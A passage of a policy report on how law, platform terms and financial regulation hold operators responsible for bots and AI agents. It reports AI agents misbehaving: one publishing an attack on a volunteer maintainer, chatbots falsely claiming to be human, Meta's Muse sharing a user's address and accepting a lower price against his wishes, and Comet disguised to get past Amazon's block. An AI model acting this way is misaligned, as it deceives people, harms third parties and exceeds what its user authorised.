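Political bots are the hardest case. A bot's claim to have lived in Fresno for 30 years is false, but a bot post that makes an honest argument under a human name may deceive readers only about who is speaking. The law doesn't cover bots used to stir up anger but not to influence a vote, or fake accounts run by hand, which made up much of the Russian campaign.

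SB 1001 would not have covered MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer software maintainer, even if the agent had posed as a human, because it was neither selling anything nor canvassing for votes. The law also does not penalise carelessness, and if an agent invents human personas without being told to, its operator may not have intended to mislead anyone. Legislators had little reason to consider this problem in 2018.

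### Seven years without a known case

California's SB 1001 doesn't name an enforcer or set a penalty. Schwartz expected courts to reject private lawsuits, because nothing in the bill's history suggested that the legislature wanted to allow them. He noted that a legislative committee had estimated that enforcement would cost the state tens of thousands of dollars, less than one full-time lawyer would cost. Prosecutors can instead use the state's general law against unfair competition, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Epiq's *California Online Bot Law*.

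Web searches turn up no prosecution or lawsuit against a bot operator under SB 1001, though court records may contain one that attracted no attention. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), a study that tested AI political bots on an invented California ballot measure, called the path to enforcement "unclear". The searches do turn up a lawsuit against a platform under the unfair competition law. The advertiser DotStrategy accused Twitter of charging it for bots' interactions with its adverts after promising to charge only for people's. *UCL claim against Twitter survives where advertiser allegedly was charged* (2020) reports that a federal court let the claim about bots proceed but dismissed the part about human-controlled fake accounts.

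A law can change behaviour without court cases if people comply with it. Firms with lawyers had some reason to comply, because lawyers have generally read SB 1001 as covering any customer service bot, according to Sampson and Van Eecke's *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*. A label also costs almost nothing. But many firms would probably have labelled their bots without the law, to avoid annoying customers. Spammers have no such reason to comply and, as far as anyone can tell, have had little to fear from the law.

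### What AB 410 would have changed

In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed keeping this narrow ban and adding a general duty to disclose. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), a bot would have had to identify itself as a bot when it first communicated with someone, answer truthfully if asked, and not try to mislead anyone about what it was. These requirements would have applied even if the bot was not selling something or campaigning and its operator did not intend to deceive.

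The duty to answer truthfully would have closed a gap in SB 1001. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) describes a test by the magazine WIRED of a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi. A notice under the chatbot's name stated that AI generated its messages, but when asked whether it was an AI, the chatbot replied that it was "the real deal". A notice like that may well satisfy SB 1001 despite the reply.

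The first version of the bill imposed these duties on the bot itself. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that the bill's definition of a bot seemed to treat AI bots as something like persons. The amended bill required the person using the bot to "ensure" that it complied. Public prosecutors could have sought a court order or a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. The bill didn't say what counted as one violation. If each missing disclosure counted separately, an operator whose agent wrote to 200 people without making the disclosure could have owed $200,000.

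The bill's word "ensure" makes no exception for operators who took reasonable care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* describes a voice bot from the company Bland AI that was instructed to disclose that it was an AI, but testers easily got it to claim to be human. An operator in that position would apparently have been liable, so the bill comes close to imposing strict liability for a bot's false claims about itself.

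The amendments also narrowed the bill. It would have applied only to bots that communicate autonomously and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. According to the Senate committee's summary, an account's output would also have had to come substantially from generative AI. The bill was meant to strengthen the law, but its new definition would have applied to the old ban too, so a simple script that posts prewritten adverts might have become lawful.

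Microsoft supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2. In August 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on its suspense file, for bills that might cost the state money, and held it there on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The bill's published history gives no reason. The committee warned in *AB 410* (2025) of unknown but possibly significant costs to the courts, where a day's hearing costs about $10,500 in staff time. The state's Department of Justice expected no significant extra work from this bill alone, which suggests it did not foresee many prosecutions.

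### Is a bot's output its operator's speech?

EFF supported the final version of SB 1001 because it covered only deceptive bots. It argued that bots often express the speech of real people "processed through a computer program", and that the First Amendment protects this speech from government interference. A requirement to label every bot would have covered harmless parodies and art projects. EFF made a similar argument against AB 410 in a letter of concern, adding that humans write the code of even sophisticated chatbots.

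The Assembly committee replied that the argument applies better to older bots than to new ones. A conventional program can output only what its programmer wrote, so its output is an extension of the programmer's speech, whereas a generative model produces sentences that nobody chose and that even its makers can't fully predict. The committee relied on a 2024 opinion in which US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the connection between what an AI does and a human's right to free speech. It also cited the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks that an AI has no more right to free speech than a toaster, but that restricting what it says may violate the rights of humans.

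The committee conceded that there would be exceptions. If someone carefully shapes a model's output to reflect their own views, the bot may be a channel for their speech, and courts would have to decide how much shaping is enough. Even then, the committee argued, courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, and AB 410 didn't restrict what bots could discuss as long as they disclosed that they were bots.

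The reply is convincing for an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator said they had not read the attack before the agent published it. It is less convincing for a hobbyist who spends weeks refining a bot to argue for their own politics. It is also consistent to hold operators liable for output that isn't their speech, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite without having expressed anything by it.

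The committee's reply does not address the objection about anonymity, which is mainly about people who aren't bots. EFF accepted that a label alone doesn't reveal who runs an account, but it feared that a general labelling rule would lead to demands for proof that unlabelled accounts belong to humans. Platforms can guess whether an account is a bot from typing rhythm or network addresses, but these methods can misclassify people who dictate their posts or use privacy software. Those people might then have to identify themselves to get their accounts back. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic and colleagues, 2024) favours stricter checks on accounts but acknowledges that these could reduce anonymity.

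Oakland Privacy stressed that many people use aliases because they could face harassment or lose their jobs for what they say, and predicted that whistleblowers would eventually use bots. It gave the example of a member who had run a Twitter bot that announced when local councils in the San Francisco Bay Area were due to discuss surveillance technology. This does little to support the case against labels, because the bot was always openly automated. The broader concern about anonymity is reasonable, although AB 410 would not have required anyone to verify who was human. Pressure to verify would have come indirectly, from platforms or prosecutors trying to find unlabelled bots.

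### Rules for large firms and AI providers

California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, avoided most of this dispute by leaving individuals out. It applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only to their customer service chatbots. These firms may not present a chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable customer is likely to be misled. During business hours, they must also make a good faith effort to connect customers with a human within 15 minutes of a request, or offer an appointment. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and allows only public prosecutors to sue.

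The penalties are higher than under AB 410, and the defendants are much easier to find. But these firms had the least to gain from pretending that their chatbots were human, since they have reputations to protect and were already subject to consumer law.

The EU puts the main duty on the company that supplies the AI. Article 50 of the AI Act requires "providers" to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers are those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and release it under their own name. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act, but not the substance of these duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start adding machine-readable marks to the content they generate. Fines can reach €15 million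 or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that this duty covers AI bots on social networks and coding agents that deal with people. They add that an agent should disclose both that it is an AI and which person it is acting for. If agents did this reliably, the victim of an agent like MJ Rathbun would know whom to complain to. But the guidelines are not binding, and according to their summary, Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI.

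The duty is also less effective once an operator can change the agent's instructions, because a hobbyist can tell the agent not to disclose that it is an AI, even if the provider set it up to do so. The Act calls users of AI "deployers" and separately requires them to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. But the exemption for personal use applies here too, and the Commission's examples of personal use include posting deepfakes on social media.

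Free agent software like OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun, is hard to classify. Open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but the guidelines exempt open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw needs a separate model to do anything, so its makers could argue that it is only a component. In that case, the hobbyist who combines it with a model might be the provider, and the personal-use exemption covers only deployers. It would be odd if the Act imposed a heavier duty on a hobbyist for assembling an agent than for using one, and the guidelines do not directly address this case.

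### Ticket brokers and sellers of fake followers

American regulators have had more success against bots that make money. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, bans bypassing security measures and purchase limits on ticket websites. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first enforced it in January 2021, when three New York ticket brokers agreed to pay $3.7 million. A suit in August 2025 was only the second time anyone had enforced it, according to Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (2025).

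In that suit, the FTC accuses Key Investment Group, a ticket reseller, of buying at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year through thousands of fake and third-party accounts. The firm allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in 2023, when the limit was six. If the allegations are true, the 2021 settlements did not deter this firm.

PYMNTS reported that the company denied ever using bots and accused the FTC of misusing a law against malicious software. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the case because the law is "not just about bots", in the words of a headline in Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. The BOTS Act is therefore easier to enforce than SB 1001, because the FTC can focus on how the buyer got past the limits, whereas a prosecutor under SB 1001 must show that an account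 was automated and what its operator intended.

Cases have since become more frequent. Elite Events and Tickets, a Georgia broker, settled for $300,000 in July 2026 (Sicurella, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*, 2026). In October the FTC sued another broker, REPS & Company, for allegedly using illegal tactics to buy millions of tickets (Newsroom America, *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics*, 2026).

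The FTC has also sued Ticketmaster itself under the Act, alleging that it failed to stop brokers from evading its ticket limits. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics*). A judge ruled in September 2026 that Ticketmaster must face the lawsuit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*).

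On social media, the best-known American case was against Devumi, which sold fake followers, views and likes to actors, athletes and others who wanted to look popular. The FTC alleged that Devumi filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers. In October 2019 the company and its owner, German Calas, settled for $2.5 million, of which he had to pay $250,000. The FTC relied on its general power to police deceptive business practices, not on a law about bots. Proskauer notes that the attorneys general of New York and Florida had already announced settlements with sellers of fake engagement in January 2019. The FTC's case was not against Devumi's customers, but a rule the agency adopted in 2024 also prohibits people from buying fake followers to misrepresent their influence for commercial purposes.

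All the defendants in these American cases were businesses or their owners. Regulators had reason to pursue them because large sums were involved, and could build cases from records of orders, payments and resales. A hobbyist who releases an agent has no customers and may leave no such records, so a regulator would first have to find out who released it.

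## Do platform terms make operators answer for their bots?

Before a bot can post messages or submit code, someone usually has to open an account for it and accept the platform's terms. These terms are a contract, so a platform can make the operator responsible without a new law, and it has whatever details the operator gave when signing up. Several services where bots are active changed their automation rules during 2026. The rules now make operators responsible for their bots, but platforms have trouble finding operators who ignore the rules, and the contracts offer little to people harmed by bots.

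### Who is responsible on paper

GitHub's current terms, in effect since April 2026, allow only humans to open accounts. Several people can direct a machine account, which the terms permit for bots, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Discord's *Developer Terms of Service* (2024) make anyone who runs a bot on the chat service "solely responsible" for it and liable for contractors who help run it. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) spelled out that from October users are responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

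Moltbook, the social network for agents that MJ Rathbun had joined, changed its position most. Its original terms made agents responsible for their own posts and expected owners to monitor them. Meta bought the site in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and the terms changed within days. According to Digital Today, they now state that agents have no legal rights and that users must take full responsibility for them. That includes responsibility for what an agent fails to do, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The clause applies to agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" and regardless of what the user intended, according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*.

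Moltbook's terms make users responsible for their agents' acts, even unintended ones, but the clause applies only between the user and Moltbook. It resembles strict liability, because users cannot excuse themselves by showing that they took care or that the agent surprised them. Its main effect is to protect Moltbook from liability for the agent. It gives an injured stranger no claim against the user, so the stranger would still need to sue for negligence, defamation or some other wrong. The clause might help a little in such a suit, since an operator who has accepted responsibility for unintended acts will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen any.

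### What operators have to reveal

The terms differ more in what they require operators to disclose:

| Platform | What the operator must provide | How others can tell it is a bot | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A developer account, a written description of the planned use, and a verified phone number to subscribe | "Automated" label, operator named in the profile, linked human-run account | Loss of developer access, or permanent suspension for bots that bypass the official interface |
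| Reddit | Registration, which Reddit has requested for existing bots | "App" label | Removal of spam and harmful bots |
| Discord | Identity and contact details, if Discord asks for them | An accurate description in the bot's profile | Anything from a warning to loss of the operator's own account or a report to the police |
| GitHub | A valid email address, with a real name optional on free accounts | No label required | Suspension or closure at any time, with or without cause |

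X has the most detailed rules. Under its *Developer Policy*, anyone who wants to run an agent there must apply for a developer account, describe in writing what the agent will do, and get X's approval before changing the agent's purpose. In its developer agreement, X (2025) also requires subscribers to provide a verified phone number. X's *About automated account labels* explains that the label marking an account as automated links it to the account of the person who manages it.

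X's developer guidelines also limit what a bot can do. A bot may reply only to people who have engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. It must stop if someone tells it to. X bans automated likes and requires operators to get its approval before using AI to write replies.

Rules like these are much easier to apply than negligence law. If MJ Rathbun had attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post on X that tagged him, the uninvited tag alone would have broken the rules, so X would not have had to decide whether the accusations were false or the operator careless.

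According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), in March 2026 Reddit began labelling the profiles of automated accounts, including some that it had identified itself, and asked operators to register existing bots so that it could contact them. Those who registered by the end of June could qualify for a payment for moving their bots to Reddit's developer platform. Reddit also encouraged people to keep their automated and personal accounts separate.

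These terms don't guarantee that a victim can learn the operator's name. X's rules for bots don't require a legal name, so the human-run account behind a bot may use a pseudonym. GitHub's email rule is even weaker. When The Register wrote to MJ Rathbun's address, it received no reply. Moltbook let people sign up through an X account, so it had little more information about them than X did. After Meta took over, Moltbook reportedly cancelled every agent's access key and required a human to complete a verification step before the agent could return.

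### Agents that act as their users

Consumer agents often have no account of their own to label. Muse, Meta's personal agent, can act through the user's existing accounts. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, asked it to help sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Robb let Muse handle messages from buyers and gave it his address as the pickup location. Muse accepted a lower price and sent the address to a buyer named Usman, who drove there with his wife and daughter. When Usman messaged from outside, Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale.

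Usman had no reason to suspect he was dealing with software, because the messages came from Robb's account and were written in the first person. Robb chose to give Muse the address and let it handle the conversations, but he says he never authorised it to accept a lower price or decide when to send the address. He chose much less of the configuration than MJ Rathbun's operator did, since Meta supplied the model and the software around it. By Robb's account, he later told Muse to stop sharing his address, tested it with friends, and saw it send the address again. A clause that made him solely responsible would be hard to defend after that, because he had given the obvious instruction and the product had not followed it.

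OpenAI's general terms for individuals make users responsible for what they put into its services and what comes out, and forbid them to present the output as human-written. The second rule made sense when people copied text out of a chatbot. But it could put a user of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, in breach if an agent sent an email in their name without mentioning AI.

British regulators have not let Meta pass all responsibility to its users. When Muse launched in the UK in November 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, stated that Meta is responsible for making it comply with data protection law. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) applies the same principle to any organisation "developing or deploying AI agents" and adds that Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. Meta also revised Muse's terms of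 use in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The authority did not publish the changed clauses, so outsiders can't tell whether they concern responsibility for what the agent does.

### What the contract gives the victim

The victim of a bot is not a party to the operator's contract with the platform. In the summary of its terms, GitHub says of disputes between users that "we will not be involved". The operator does promise to indemnify GitHub, which means covering its losses and legal costs if someone makes a claim against GitHub over the operator's use of the site. If Shambaugh had sued GitHub for hosting the attack on him, GitHub could have billed MJ Rathbun's operator, assuming it could find them. The indemnity would have given Shambaugh nothing in a suit against the operator.

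Discord's terms require a bot's operator to protect both the company and its "users" against claims and losses connected with the bot. But the terms also exclude "third party beneficiary rights", which sometimes allow an outsider to enforce a contract made for their benefit. A user harmed by a bot therefore depends on Discord to enforce the promise. Discord limits its own liability under these terms to the greater of $100 or six months of the operator's fees.

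Many bots do a little harm to a lot of people, who might want to sue together. X's terms bar class actions against the company wherever the law permits, and send most disputes with users outside Europe to courts in Texas.

Closing an account can even hurt the victim, because GitHub deletes the user's profile and repositories within 90 days unless it has a legal reason to keep them. Contributions to other people's projects remain. A victim who wants a court to order GitHub to disclose its information about an operator needs to seek the order before the deletion, or at least ask GitHub to preserve the records.

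### Wikipedia's approval process

English Wikipedia requires operators to get permission before running a bot, whereas most platforms let them start one and answer questions later. The operator files a public request that describes what the bot will do, how often it will edit and how closely someone will supervise it. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, discusses the request and usually allows a short trial, limited to a set number of edits or days. The group examines the trial edits before approving the bot for that task only.

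The bot gets a separate account, and its page names the operator. The operator must answer questions about the bot promptly and repair any damage it does. If the bot malfunctions or strays from its approved task, any administrator can block it at once, without first establishing who was at fault.

Operators are usually identified by a username rather than a legal name. This still works reasonably well because people who ask to run bots tend to have edited under that username for years, and their reputation among other editors would take a long time to rebuild. An operator who ignores complaints risks losing both the bot and other editors' trust. MJ Rathbun's operator had nothing comparable to lose on GitHub, where the agent's account was only days old.

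An agent would struggle to pass Wikipedia's approval process. "Find and fix bugs in scientific software" is a much looser task than the volunteers normally approve, and a trial would reveal little about an agent that can rewrite its own instructions afterwards. One of Discord's rules could help. Once Discord has reviewed a bot, the operator may not materially change what it does without submitting it for review again. A sensible version for agents would count a new model, new permissions or an edited personality file as a material change.

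The process also depends on conditions that other sites lack. Volunteers can undo a bad edit with a click, which is much easier than undoing an email or a purchase. Wikipedia receives few enough requests for people to read each one, which would be much harder on a large commercial platform. Approval also doesn't stop an operator who never asks for it and runs the bot from an account that looks like a human's.

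### Bots that nobody declared

*Social Media Bot Policies* tested in 2024 whether platforms notice bot accounts. The researchers opened accounts by hand on X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit and Mastodon, using invented birthdays and new email addresses. They then had a program post material from OpenAI's models by clicking and typing in a web browser, as a person would. They avoided the official interfaces for bots because platforms monitor those.

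Meta's platforms put up the most obstacles. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts as fake before allowing a fourth, and Threads asked for a phone number. TikTok repeatedly required CAPTCHAs. The bot eventually posted on all eight platforms. The researchers checked its posts until the end of July 2024 and found that no platform had removed or flagged any of them.

The paper's conclusion that every platform failed is too harsh. On Reddit the bot broke no rule, because it posted in a private forum that the researchers had created. Nearly all the posts consisted of the word "test", and for ethical reasons the bot never contacted anyone, so other users had little reason to report it. But nobody noticed when the bot broke explicit rules against this kind of automation on X and LinkedIn, or when it omitted the required bot label and its owner's name on Mastodon. The study is more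 than two years old and does not show how well the platforms would do now.

A University of Zurich experiment was a more realistic test, though it was designed to measure persuasion. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there under false identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, they first used another model to infer the reader's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from past posts, so they could tailor the argument. The researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it, so the accounts were not strictly bots, but they deceived readers in the same way.

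The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. Reddit later said that it had detected many of the accounts, but others survived until the researchers themselves informed the moderators, who told the forum's members in April 2025. Several sanctions followed:

- Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.
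- The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. The university initially defended the project's value, but the researchers agreed not to publish their results.
- The moderators filed an ethics complaint and published the names of the accounts, while respecting the researchers' request not to be named themselves.

The ban was the only sanction on this list that an anonymous operator would also have faced, and it had almost no effect on the researchers because their experiment was already over. They lost much more by giving up publication, which they did because they had identified themselves and had an employer and a professional reputation, neither of which came from Reddit's contract.

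In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would use outside services to check whether some users were human. His March 2026 announcement, "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", combined the new labels with selective human verification, as PPC Land (2026) reported. According to Biometric Update, Reddit was still weighing different methods. Such checks can establish that a person is present without revealing who it is. They would make it harder to run dozens of fake accounts, but wouldn't help a victim identify whom to sue.

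### Can a platform forbid an agent its user has authorised?

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told the company to stop and sued it in November 2025, partly under the main US law against hacking. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser and released an update to get around a technical block. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the same right to enter the account as the customer.

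On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and held that Amazon was likely to succeed under the hacking law. She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold.

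Chesney's reasoning follows a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power's service entered Facebook accounts with their owners' consent and carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and comes to the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw him out even though his friend agreed to let him use the box. The court also held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the hacking law. The platform has to withdraw permission, as Facebook did with its letter.

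If this reasoning holds, an operator who receives a clear ban and sends the agent back in through a new account may be breaking the law as well as the platform's terms, which gives the platform a stronger case than the contract alone. But Amazon sued Perplexity, which supplied the agent and was easy to find, rather than the shoppers who used it. With a hobbyist running free software at home, the platform would first have to get its notice to the operator and then show that the same person was behind the new account.

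A platform that can exclude any agent can also exclude careful ones that threaten its business. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools and earns money from advertisements that an agent can ignore, and Perplexity has accused it of bullying a competitor. The shopper whose instructions the agent was following has little say in the decision.

### Fast sanctions and cheap accounts

The best argument for leaving enforcement to platforms is speed. A platform can suspend an account within minutes, without proving damage, carelessness or intent. Amazon needed four months to obtain even a preliminary order, and a court then suspended that order. When a bot is spamming thousands of people or repeatedly submitting malicious code, stopping it quickly may matter more than establishing who was at fault.

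Acting quickly makes mistakes more likely, because the platform both accuses the operator and decides the case. Discord lets operators appeal, while GitHub reserves the right in its terms to close an account without notice or a reason. Losing an account this way is tolerable if it only runs a throwaway bot, but much less so for a programmer whose work and professional contacts are on the site.

The larger weakness is that a determined operator can open another account. *Social Media Bot Policies* estimates that someone willing to spend a few hours could repeat the paper's procedure about a hundred times. Phone checks add little to the cost in many countries. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account past a phone check. The average was about 26 US cents for an American number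 and 10 cents for a British one, but nearly five dollars for a Japanese one. GitHub's limit of one free machine account per person is hard to enforce because the site requires only an email address as proof of identity.

Platforms can make a ban a stronger deterrent by tying the bot to something its operator would miss. In a trial that began in 2023, X charged new users in New Zealand and the Philippines a dollar a year to post. That fee is trivial for a hobbyist with one agent but adds up for someone running thousands. Discord can suspend the operator's own account along with the bot. This is probably a better deterrent for individuals, especially those who have used the service for years, though it would not deter someone who had only recently created both accounts.

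Even an immediate ban can come too late to prevent harm. Closing MJ Rathbun's account as soon as the attack on Shambaugh appeared would have prevented further posts, but people could already have read or copied the attack, and Shambaugh would still not have known who was responsible.

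## How do financial markets make traders answer for their algorithms?

Within minutes, a faulty trading program can lose more money than its owner has, so dealing with it afterwards, as social media platforms mostly do with harmful bots, would often be too late. Regulators in the US, the EU and India therefore require a regulated firm to check automated orders before they reach an exchange, and to know whose orders they are. Most of these rules apply to professional firms, but India recently extended them to amateurs who build their own bots.

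### How an order reaches the exchange

Suppose someone writes a program that buys 100 shares in a company whenever the price drops by 2 percent in a day. The order then goes through several stages, with someone responsible at each:

1. The trader opens an account with a broker, which has to verify the trader's identity, and deposits money. The trader connects the program to the broker's API, an interface through which programs send each other instructions.
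2. The price drops, and the program sends an order without asking anyone. The trader owns whatever it buys and bears any loss.
3. The broker's computers check the order and reject it if it is suspiciously large, oddly priced or more than the trader can pay for. The broker answers to its regulator for these checks.
4. The exchange checks the order again and matches it with someone else's. It can cut off a program that malfunctions.
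5. If the trader can't pay, the broker or another firm that guaranteed the trade has to pay instead. The broker and the exchange both keep records of the order.

Some American brokers used to skip the third stage and let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, a practice called naked access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended it with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that brokers must block orders that exceed a preset credit limit, appear to be mistakes, or involve securities the customer isn't allowed to trade. With limited exceptions, brokers must keep these checks under their "direct and exclusive control", so customers can't loosen them. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, set the agent's permissions alone, without needing anyone's approval.

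The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders. A broker isn't automatically liable for every bad order that gets through, so the standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. But the SEC can act against a broker with poor controls before anyone suffers damage, while a person can sue for negligence only after suffering it.

### Records that name the program and the person

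Germany required traders to label their algorithms before the rest of the EU did. Its High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 made high-frequency firms obtain a licence, even if they traded only with their own money. It also required exchanges to have their members flag each order an algorithm generated and identify that algorithm.

The EU adopted similar rules in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which took effect in January 2018. Article 17 requires firms that use trading algorithms to control the risks, notify their regulator, and describe their strategies if the regulator asks. A broker that gives customers direct electronic access to an exchange must monitor those customers and remains responsible for ensuring they follow the rules.

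The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order. The firm must have a kill switch that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. For each material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

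MJ Rathbun's operator could not have met that last requirement, because the operator couldn't date the changes to the agent's personality file. A trading firm with the same gap in its records would be in breach even if the changes had done no harm.

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and regulators needed months to work out what had happened. The SEC then ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order in shares and options from the customer to the final trade. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send it the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, because a breach could expose millions of people. Investigators can still track a customer's orders by a code and ask the broker for the name.

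### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large New Jersey brokerage, was subject to the Market Access Rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. It had prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, but a technician did not copy the code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had abandoned years earlier. On the server without the new code, the setting switched on the old function, which kept sending orders because it could not detect when they had been filled.

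City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that Knight's software sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, this left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and about $3.15 billion of bets against another 74. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which triggered the old function on those servers too.

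Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it within days, and a rival took it over the following year. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight for failing to have adequate safeguards or review them adequately. This was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

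The penalty for Knight's carelessness was less than 3 percent of its trading loss. Knight bore that loss because it owned what its software had bought and the exchanges cancelled the trades in only a few stocks. By contrast, the operator of an agent that defames someone bears none of the harm unless the victim manages to sue.

Knight also had no independent broker to catch its mistake, because it was both the operator and the broker. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

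### Spoofing by Coscia and Sarao

Pre-trade checks do little against a trader who misuses a program on purpose. In spoofing, a trader places large orders that they intend to cancel, so that others misjudge supply and demand and the price moves in the trader's favour. Each order may look valid and be within the credit limit. Placing it is an offence because the trader intends to cancel it, and a broker's computer can't check that intention in advance.

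Michael Coscia, a New Jersey futures trader, made about $1.4 million by spoofing in under three months in 2011. His programs placed a small genuine order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. The programmer who wrote them testified that Coscia had wanted something that would act "like a decoy". The trading records were consistent with this testimony, since on one exchange about 36 percent of his small orders were filled but only 0.08 percent of his large ones. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted him in the first criminal trial under the US ban on spoofing, and he was sentenced to three years in prison.

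Coscia could not argue that his programs had surprised him, because they had done exactly what he told them to do. At Knight, by contrast, nobody had wanted any of the four million orders. An operator's instructions can therefore show whether the operator was careless or acted deliberately, if someone has kept them or can testify to them. This will be harder to show with an agent, which might discover for itself that misleading orders are profitable. Like the man whose agent broke into a gym's booking system, its operator would not have intended the wrongdoing.

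Navinder Singh Sarao traded futures from his parents' house in west London, using commercial software that he had paid to have customised. American prosecutors accused him of years of spoofing, including on the day of the flash crash. British police arrested him in April 2015, almost five years after the crash.

Anonymity did not cause the delay, since Sarao's broker had his name and the Chicago exchange where he traded had questioned his orders by the time of the crash. Later that month he told his broker he had called the exchange and told it to "kiss my ass". The official report on the crash, published in September 2010, concentrated on a mutual fund's huge automated sale and did not mention him. Investigators turned to him after another day trader noticed the pattern in old market data and tipped them off.

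Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to pay about $38.6 million, but he had lost much of his fortune in bad investments. After he helped the authorities with other cases, a judge sentenced him in 2020 to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. How much he contributed to the crash remains in dispute. Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had customised the software, but a judge dismissed one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case.

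A name on record would have greatly helped someone like Scott Shambaugh, the victim of MJ Rathbun's attack. But Sarao's case suggests that a name is much less useful when nobody is looking for the pattern of misconduct, or when an exchange suspects it but doesn't follow up.

### The failure of Regulation AT

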